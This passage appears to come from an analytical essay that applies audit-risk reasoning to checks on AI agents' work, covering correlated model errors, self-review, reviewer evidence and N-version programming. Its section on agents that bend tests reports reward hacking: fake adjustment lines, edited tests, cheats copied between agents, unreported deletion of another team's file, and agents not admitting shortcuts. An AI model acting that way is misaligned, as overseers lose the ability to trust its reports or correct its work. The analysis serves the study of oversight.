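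The review in a fresh session did score higher than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7. The two sets of reviews were in different languages, which may explain part of the difference. These results are the most favorable evidence here for self-review, since they suggest that a single reread in the original session works about as well as a review in a fresh one. But both missed more than 70 percent of the planted errors.

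Self-review may also suffer from self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favor its own responses when acting as a judge. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues found that leading models recognized and favored their own output, and that models that were better at recognizing it favored it more. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a model's own answer is sometimes better. Researchers therefore compare the model's choices with human ratings or with the judgments of models that wrote neither answer.

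A model's bias toward its own answers may persist in a fresh session, because a model that recognizes its own style can still do so in a new conversation. The effect on control risk is unclear, because preferring one's own answer to another is different from missing an error in it, and a preference rate cannot be used in the audit risk formula.

### Gaps that a model takes into every session

Suppose a government changes a payroll tax rate after a model's training data ends. An agent running on that model uses the old rate in both a cash forecast and its test of the forecast. A fresh session of the same model also writes a test using the old rate, so the forecast passes both tests. Giving the model the current tax table would fix the problem. A different model could catch the error if its training data included the new rate.

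Planted errors are a poor guide to this kind of failure, because researchers often plant errors that the model knows how to correct. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, although the same change helped greatly with planted errors.

Not all of the remaining 89 percent or more are gaps in knowledge, since a model may be able to recognize an error and still overlook it in someone else's work. The result still fits the experiment on code and tests, where the tests missed three-quarters of the faults even when the tester had never seen the program.

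Better inputs do not solve the problem either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger the faults, along with explicit descriptions of the intended behavior, but the resulting tests detected at most about 30 percent of the faults. Even with a suitable input, the model must still state the correct output, and a model that got this wrong when writing the program may well get it wrong again in the test.

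### Work and checks that use the same faulty data

Suppose the company's sales system exports a file that lists the northern region twice. The agent adds up the file to build its forecast, then tests the forecast by comparing its sales total with the total in the file. The totals agree because both count the northern region twice.

A fresh session, a different model, or a careful human who relies on the same file will also find that the totals agree. The check has to use another source, such as the company's bank deposits. Cushing and Loebbecke had the same concern about auditors whose detailed tests rely on a client's unreliable records.

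As with frauds designed to pass every check, a small share of such errors can account for much of the audit risk. If 30 of the 300 errors in the running example come from a file that both the agent and the reviewer trust, audit risk is at least 0.03, even if they catch every other error.

There is little direct evidence about how often agents' mistakes carry over into their own tests and reviews. The closest evidence comes from machine learning, where an agent trains a model and then tests it on data the model has not seen. If the agent trains the model on the test data, the score no longer measures performance on unseen data. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark called RewardHackingAgents that detects this by logging which files an agent opens. In this case, the check fails even if the test data is correct, because the model has already been trained on it.

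### Agents that bend the test or the report

In the first four cases, the agent may be trying to do the task properly. But an agent can also learn to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a cash forecast must agree with the bank balance but is off by $40,000, the agent might add a $40,000 line called "other adjustments" and report that the test passed. This resembles a manager overriding a control, because the error gets through no matter how good the original test was.

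In programming, agents can cheat by writing code that returns the expected answers to the known tests, or by editing the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment that made both easy, then tried to detect the cheating with hidden tests, checks for edited files and another model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

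Rates of cheating differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

The table shows some of the rates and their effect on the running example. The risks are illustrative and are based on three assumptions: a cheating agent always gets its error past its own tests, control risk is otherwise 0.20, and the reviewer still misses a quarter of the errors that reach review. For Gemini 4 Neon, control risk is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.20, or about 0.26.

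| Model | Runs with cheating | Control risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.23 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.61 | 0.046 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.70 | 0.053 |

The choice of model can therefore more than triple the audit risk. The true effect could be larger, because an agent has the most reason to cheat on tasks it cannot do properly, which are also the tasks where its draft is wrong. It could also be smaller, because Gray Swan counts other misconduct besides rigged tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

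Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Rates also depend heavily on the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on one early set of tasks, as quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

Starting a fresh session does not remove an agent's incentive to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Training can also make cheating a habit. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a model that learned to cheat in training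 environments that rewarded cheating, and then behaved badly outside them too.

A fresh session can still prevent an agent from copying earlier cheats. In Vaid's experiments, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, the share that cheated was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. In a team of agents that shares its history, one rigged test can therefore lead to many, and the agents' failures will be correlated.

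Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in a set of British cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they called the shortcuts wrong less than half the time. The AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, found the cheating by having another model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

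## How much independence a second model or a human reviewer adds

A fresh session of the same model has the same gaps and habits from training. A model from another developer may not have them, but models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so a second model usually adds less than its test scores suggest. A person probably has different gaps and habits, and people's mistakes seem more varied, but a person who relies on the agent's account of its work loses much of that advantage.

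### Two models with the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. The chance rate is lower because most questions on that leaderboard have ten options.

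These rates matter when a reviewer checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. If the answers differ, the reviewer knows something is wrong, even if its own answer is wrong too. An error goes undetected only when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the reviewer gets 40 percent of the agent's failed questions wrong. If their wrong answers matched at the chance rate for Helm, about 13 percent of the agent's errors would go undetected, compared with 24 percent if they matched at the 60 percent rate.

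A shared developer explains only part of the overlap. On Helm, two models from one company matched about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

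The study does not establish why accurate models agree more. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models develop similar internal representations. Selection could also contribute, because accurate models answer the easy questions correctly and miss those with one especially tempting wrong answer.

Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 questions and all the models answer those questions correctly. The grader would count them as shared errors. Suppose also that two weak models both get 300 other questions wrong, and two strong models both get 30 others wrong. If each pair gives the same wrong answer on only a third of these real errors, the weak pair matches on 130 of 330 questions, or 39 percent, and the strong pair on 40 of 60, or 67 percent. The strong pair would look much more alike even though neither pair matched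 more often than chance on its real errors.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the kind of correlation that the joint miss formula needs. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 people chose most often. He scored each model's answers as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then calculated the correlation between the scores for each pair of models. The correlations averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

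To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between them. If each vote has variance v and every pair has correlation r, the average of n votes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula. For the nine judges, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

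With the same correlation, other panels would be worth:

| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

The limit is 1/r, so no number of further judges with the same correlation could provide three independent votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. His calculation allowed for some items being harder than others, measuring difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the shortfall, or 14 percent with finer categories. But items that are hard for models need not be hard for people, so difficulty may explain more of the shortfall than he estimated.

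All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Multiplying their error rates, which assumes independent errors, predicts 0.04 such items. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of these. On the other 29 they all gave the same wrong answer, so someone using the panel would have seen no disagreement to warn them.

The number of effective votes measures how noisy an average is, and it does not work as the number of independent checks when multiplying miss rates. The average judge was wrong on about 32 percent of items. Raising that rate to the power of 2.18, the number of effective votes, gives a prediction of 86 items that every judge gets wrong, well above the actual 51. For two checkers, using the correlation directly works better. At a correlation of 0.391, a second judge would be wrong on about 59 percent of the items the first got wrong, compared with 32 percent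 of all items. A correlation of about this size more than doubles audit risk in the running example.

Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

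Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human answers is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. These figures imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. He drew the ten answers to each question at random from those given by 100 people, so he did not compare nine individuals with nine models.

This comparison favors people in two ways. Drawing the answers at random removes any habits that would make two particular people err together. The answer key is also the most common human answer, so an error that most people make is scored as correct. People may well be more independent than models, but a fair test needs an answer key that doesn't come from the same people.

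### Forecasts, legal questions and agreement

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation in forecasting. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes". Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

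Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from measuring errors as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have an error correlation of 1 merely because they were equally uninformed. The human figures come from earlier work, so they may not be comparable. The 0.77 also can't be used in the joint miss formula, because forecast errors are not scored as 0 or 1.

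*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This matters more for review than for voting, because a single well-founded objection can stop flawed work even if 14 other reviewers accept it. Someone must still work out which objections are well founded.

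There were only five questions that every model got wrong, and some of these were poor. One depended on a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. Such questions make models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether a shared tendency to pick certain answer letters could explain why models give the same wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on the same 15 of 46 difficult science questions, and their wrong answers matched on 10 of those 15 (67 percent). The letter tendency alone would have produced a match about 31 percent of the time. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, but each comparison rests on 15 questions or fewer, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

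Agreement between repeated answers from one model was not a reliable sign that the answer was correct either. Ding's data included 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each question. When at least 80 percent of them agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

In all of these experiments, models answered questions without seeing each other's work. The reviewer of an agent's spreadsheet reads finished work, may be able to run it, and only has to find a fault. Running the work produces new information, which could make the reviewer's misses less correlated with the agent's errors. Reading the agent's reasoning could make them more correlated. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in code review. His 0.391 therefore makes a correlation near 0.4 plausible for models from different developers, but it is not an estimate for any particular agent and reviewer.

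### Checking one's own answer, a relative's or a stranger's

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to a review, because the models judged complete solutions. The test covered 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems, including sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

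One measure of the benefit is "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the running example, 700 of 1,000 drafts are sound. A reviewer who accepts all the sound drafts and 25 percent of the flawed ones accepts 775 in total. About 90 percent of those are sound, so the gain is about 20 percentage points. If the reviewer accepts 60 percent of the flawed drafts instead, the gain falls to about 10 points.

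On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers from related models, and most from checking answers from unrelated ones. The strongest reasoning models gained negligibly from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the solutions from one reasoning family and 73 percent of those from another, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from two older families.

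This ranking may partly reflect how many errors there are to remove. When a strong model checks its own answers, it has few errors to find, but it has many when it checks weaker models' answers. If 95 percent of a model's answers are already right, no verifier can raise its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

The rates at which models accepted wrong answers are therefore better evidence of shared blind spots. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. This held even between families, so a model from a different family may still solve the problem in a similar way.

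Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A verifier can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. A second model may therefore be more useful for checking the arithmetic in an agent's cash forecast than for spotting an outdated tax rate.

Lu and colleagues found that model family mattered, but Kohli found that it made little difference. The tasks may explain why. Kohli's judges classified sentences that none of them had written, so they had no familiar reasoning to favor. A model that reviews a solution from its own family may accept the reasoning because it would have produced similar reasoning itself.

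*The Specification as Quality Gate*, a 2026 paper on code review, makes the stronger claim that a model that writes code and a model from the same family that reviews it are "two samples from the same prior", and that the joint miss rate of two correlated checkers approaches that of either one alone. This would be true at the highest possible correlation, but Kohli's same-family pairs were well below that, at about 0.44. The paper's argument is more persuasive when the reviewer has no specification, because the reviewer can then only compare the code with itself.

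Measuring what a second model adds on real code also requires running the same model twice for comparison. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes giving the same code change to OpenAI's Codex and to Claude Opus, each of which found problems that the other missed. But the two had different budgets and permissions, and nobody had measured how many new problems a second run of the same model would find. The extra findings could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

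### AI reviews of agents' code

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often AI reviewers miss errors in agents' work. They had three Claude 5.5 models each review the same 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that various agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a later recheck showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but they did not see the stronger tests or the official fix.

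At high effort, Opus accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49 percent and Haiku 51 percent. Each rejected 2 to 4 of the 35 correct ones. Because every wrong patch had already passed one set of tests, these acceptance rates are close to the conditional detection risk that the formula requires. With a detection risk of 0.45 instead of 0.25, audit risk in the running example would be 0.027.

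The true rates may be lower because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something the original request did not ask for. Accepting such a patch could be correct. In every setting, the reviewers did best on the few patches that clearly failed to meet the request.

Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. With so small a sample, the true rate of change could be as high as 16 percent, but a second review by the same model at the same setting seems to add very little. All three models also reviewed three extra patches, two of them wrong, at three levels of effort, and they accepted the patch in all 27 reviews. This is a small example of related models missing the same errors, and the study did not include a reviewer from another developer for comparison.

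### Evidence that the agent supplies

Suppose a person reviews the cash forecast. The agent sends them a summary, a list of passing tests and the three sheets it selected as most important. The person reads all of this carefully but finds nothing wrong, because the duplicated northern sales are on a fourth sheet that the agent didn't send.

A reviewer's detection risk depends on skill and on which errors the evidence could reveal. In the running example, 60 errors reach the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer notices 90 percent of those visible in the evidence. If the agent's package makes 20 visible, the reviewer catches 18 and misses 42, so detection risk is 0.70. If the same reviewer opens the whole workbook and the company's bank records, and these make 50 visible, the reviewer catches 45 and misses 15, so detection risk is 0.25. Audit risk is 0.042 in the first case and 0.015 in the second,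 although the reviewer's skill is the same.

Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. When auditors use information the company produced, they must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls over it.

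For the cash forecast, a statement obtained from the bank is therefore better evidence than a sales total in the agent's workbook. If the agent retypes the bank's figures into the workbook, the reviewer should treat them as the agent's evidence. Running the tests is better than reading that they passed. Completeness matters too, since the three sheets the agent selected may all be accurate but leave out relevant information.

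The standard also treats a company's internal information as more reliable when its controls are effective. This gives little assurance to someone reviewing an agent's work, because the reviewer is looking for errors that the agent's own tests missed. A source outside the agent is not always enough either, since the duplicated northern sales came from the company's own file.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, used AI models as reviewers to test how much the source of the evidence matters. Their main set was 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in open-source software. Of these, 101 failed official tests that the agent did not have. In 76 of the failed attempts, the agent had left out something the fix required.

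In one case, an agent was asked to make a Django function reject values other than true and false. It added a check in the right place and wrote a test for it, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the function still accepted 1. The patch and its test looked convincing and gave no sign that anything was missing.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of evidence. "Testimony" is what the agent writes, including its summary and the test results it reports. "Structured" evidence organizes the changes and lists possible gaps, but nobody has checked it. "Grounded" evidence comes from a check that the reviewing side ran.

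Testimony and the code changes were not enough for reviewers to catch bad patches reliably. A small model that saw only the changes accepted all nine omissions in an early set, and GPT-4.1's catch rate was 27 percent. Giving reviewers the agent's full record did not solve the problem. Structured evidence raised GPT-4.1's catch rate on the early set to 91 percent, but the model also rejected 86 percent of the good patches, so it was rejecting more patches without getting much better at telling good ones from bad.

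The researchers then gave the same reviewers the results of the official tests. On 122 other attempts, of which 90 were defective, the results were:

| Reviewer | Defects rejected, structured evidence | Defects rejected, official tests | Good patches rejected, structured evidence | Good patches rejected, official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
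| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

When given the official test results, the smallest reviewer did far better than the largest reviewers did without them. But the comparison is nearly circular, because the same tests determined which patches counted as defective. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, it shows what a reviewer could do if someone had already run a decisive check.

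They also tried to produce such checks without the official tests. A model wrote a new test, and the system kept it only if it failed on the original code, which showed that it tested something the fix was supposed to change. Rejecting a patch that still failed the new test was right 82 percent of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30 percent of the time. About 26 percent of all patches in this set were good, so a pass was hardly better than no evidence. The complete system caught 76 percent of the defects but rejected 66 percent of the good patches.

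The agent's own account had some value. In a separate test, agents' reports revealed 19 of 24 deliberately created omissions. A reviewer should therefore read the report, especially for the problems it discloses. The absence of other problems from the report is much weaker evidence that none exist, because an agent cannot report an error it has not noticed.

These reviewers were models, and people may respond differently to a confident summary. Studies of pull requests, which are code changes submitted for others to approve, give some idea of what people do in practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Duma et al., 2026) found that many AI-written pull requests received no review. Automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that did take place, and people often steered the agent instead of examining the code independently. A person's name on a pull request is therefore weak evidence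 of an independent human check.

Other findings suggest that people look more closely at agents' code. The same paper reports that Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean greater care or worse code, and neither study measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

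Agents' descriptions of their changes are sometimes wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7 percent of pull requests had descriptions that seriously conflicted with the code, for example by listing changes the agent had not made. These pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, which suggests reviewers often noticed a problem. An error is harder to notice when the description matches the code but leaves the error out, as in the Django example.

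### What people find that models miss

The best evidence that people catch errors that several models all miss comes from scientific peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that studied shared wrong answers) collected reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Each paper had reviews from the journal's human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms.

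Overall, the AI reviewers were at least as good as the human reviewers. The scientists rated 60 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human had raised, and most of these were correct.

Even so, the three AI reviewers together raised only 46 percent of the points that the human reviewers had made. They raised 59 percent of the human criticisms that the scientists rated as correct, significant and well supported.

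The AI reviewers also tended to miss the same points. A single AI reviewer raised about 27 percent of the human points. If the three had missed points independently, together they would have raised 1 − 0.73³, or about 61 percent. They actually raised about 47 percent, almost exactly what two independent reviewers would have raised. For the best human criticisms, the three were also equivalent to about two independent reviewers. This roughly agrees with Kohli's result that extra models add little, although the task is very different.

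The researchers' most striking comparison is less reliable. They report that 21 percent of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers and 5 percent for a human and an AI. But these percentages depend on how many criticisms each review contains. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and these match one for one, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25 percent. If they each make nine, only 9 of 81 match, or 11 percent. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine, so some of the difference between 21 and 3 percent comes from the number of criticisms alone.

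The instructions limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, so a reviewer may have noticed problems that it left out. The ratings also do not give a detection risk, because they cover criticisms of papers rather than a known set of errors. Still, some of the AI reviewers' recurring weaknesses would lead them to miss the same problems. They often did not know the conventions of a narrow field, and they lost track of material spread over many files. An expert in the field can make up for the first weakness, and someone who knows a company's business could do the same when reviewing an agent's cash forecast.

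These human reviewers were specialists who worked from the manuscript itself and wrote their reviews without seeing the three AI reviews. A person checking an agent's work may lack these advantages. A manager who reads an agent's summary and sees that the tests passed has none of them, so the peer-review results are a poor guide to what that manager will catch.

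## Modelling failures that share a cause

Software engineers faced correlated errors decades before AI models were used to check one another. Starting in the late 1970s, some hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

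By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the lights red. Some advocates hoped to save on testing by accepting any output on which two programs agreed. Writing every program several times was expensive, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that AI can write programs cheaply.

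### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether 27 separately written programs failed independently. Students wrote the programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

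The programs were good: six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

Over a million inputs, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Their error correlation was only about 0.22, yet their joint failures were over a hundred times more common than the product of their failure rates implies.

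The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so habits picked up at one university do not explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

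Voting still reduced failures about 17-fold. According to figures that Knight and Leveson published later, a single program failed about 700 times in a million, and an average group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million, a reduction of several hundred-fold.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence for the one problem they tested, and did not claim that N-version programming never works. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

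### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* presents Knight and Leveson's side of the dispute, but it quotes the critics' objections at length and answers them.

The critics mainly objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Avizienis wrote that the numbers measured only the quality of a "casual programming process". He and Lyu had run a study in which six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

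Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed together. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, as they had seen in their own programs. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. As for quality, their programs failed far less often than those in the one earlier UCLA experiment with published failure rates, although Knight and Leveson admitted that its test cases may have been harder.

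The most persuasive evidence in the reply is a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs. Knight and Leveson describe its development method as closely related to the one used at UCLA, and the group that analyzed the results, which included Kelly, also rejected independence. A better process may still reduce joint failures, but nobody had shown that it makes them as rare as independence would imply.

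Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is more directly relevant to review. Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failing whenever two of its programs failed, even if their outputs differed. Joseph argued that only matching wrong outputs could mislead the vote. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but someone comparing two cash forecasts can stop and investigate when they disagree. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, where recounting the votes one result at a time, as the critics had suggested, gave the same figures.

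### Inputs that differ in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, this gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

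The first term is the product expected under independence, and the variance cannot be negative. The two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. The earlier example of easy and hard tasks uses the same argument.

When failures are rare, the probability that programs fail together can be much larger than the product of their individual failure probabilities. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, 99 percent of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10 percent of programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed independence would conclude that five versions were enough for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion, but Eckhardt and Lee calculate that it would take 17.

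Adding versions can even make a majority vote worse. If 60 percent of programmers get a certain input wrong, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the number of versions grows. Review avoids this problem if a single objection is enough to stop the work. Extra reviewers then keep reducing the risk from errors that some reviewers would catch, but not from errors that all reviewers would miss.

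The model treats all the programs as products of one population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficult inputs. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in the earlier formula for a builder and a verifier. A covariance can be negative, so programs developed by two methods with different weak points can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. They also found a way to choose the best mix of methods for certain systems that need only one version to work, the case closest to review. They found no comparably simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote.

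An engineer cannot use either model to determine how dependent two particular programs are. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude from the later literature that several versions are more reliable than one, but that researchers disagree about how much more and find the dependence hard to measure. Debugging can also change the dependence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

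Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail. An AI agent's checks are easier to study because they fail much more often. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, a few hundred known errors are enough to estimate how often both miss the same error.

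### The beta factor

Engineers who design redundant equipment often use a simpler model, the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. A plant might have two backup pumps. Either may fail because its bearing wears out, or both may fail in a flood. The beta factor is the fraction of one pump's failures that come from a cause shared with the other.

The same model applies to review. For a share g of the errors, a shared cause defeats every checker. On all other errors the checkers miss independently, the agent's checks with probability q₁ and the reviewer with probability q₂. The agent's overall miss rate, c, and the reviewer's, d, are then:

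c = g + (1 − g)q₁

d = g + (1 − g)q₂

Both checkers miss an error if the shared cause strikes, or if it doesn't and each misses separately:

J = g + (1 − g)q₁q₂

In the running example, c is 0.20 and d is 0.25. Suppose that g is 0.10, perhaps because one in ten of the agent's errors comes from a sales file that the agent and the reviewer both trust. Solving the first two equations gives q₁ = 0.111 and q₂ = 0.167. The 300 flawed drafts then divide as follows:

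```
300 flawed drafts
├── 30: the shared cause defeats every checker       g = 0.10
└── 270: no shared cause
    ├── 240: the agent's checks catch the error
    └── 30: the agent's checks miss it               q₁ = 0.111
        ├── 25: the reviewer catches it
        └── 5: the reviewer misses it                q₂ = 0.167
```

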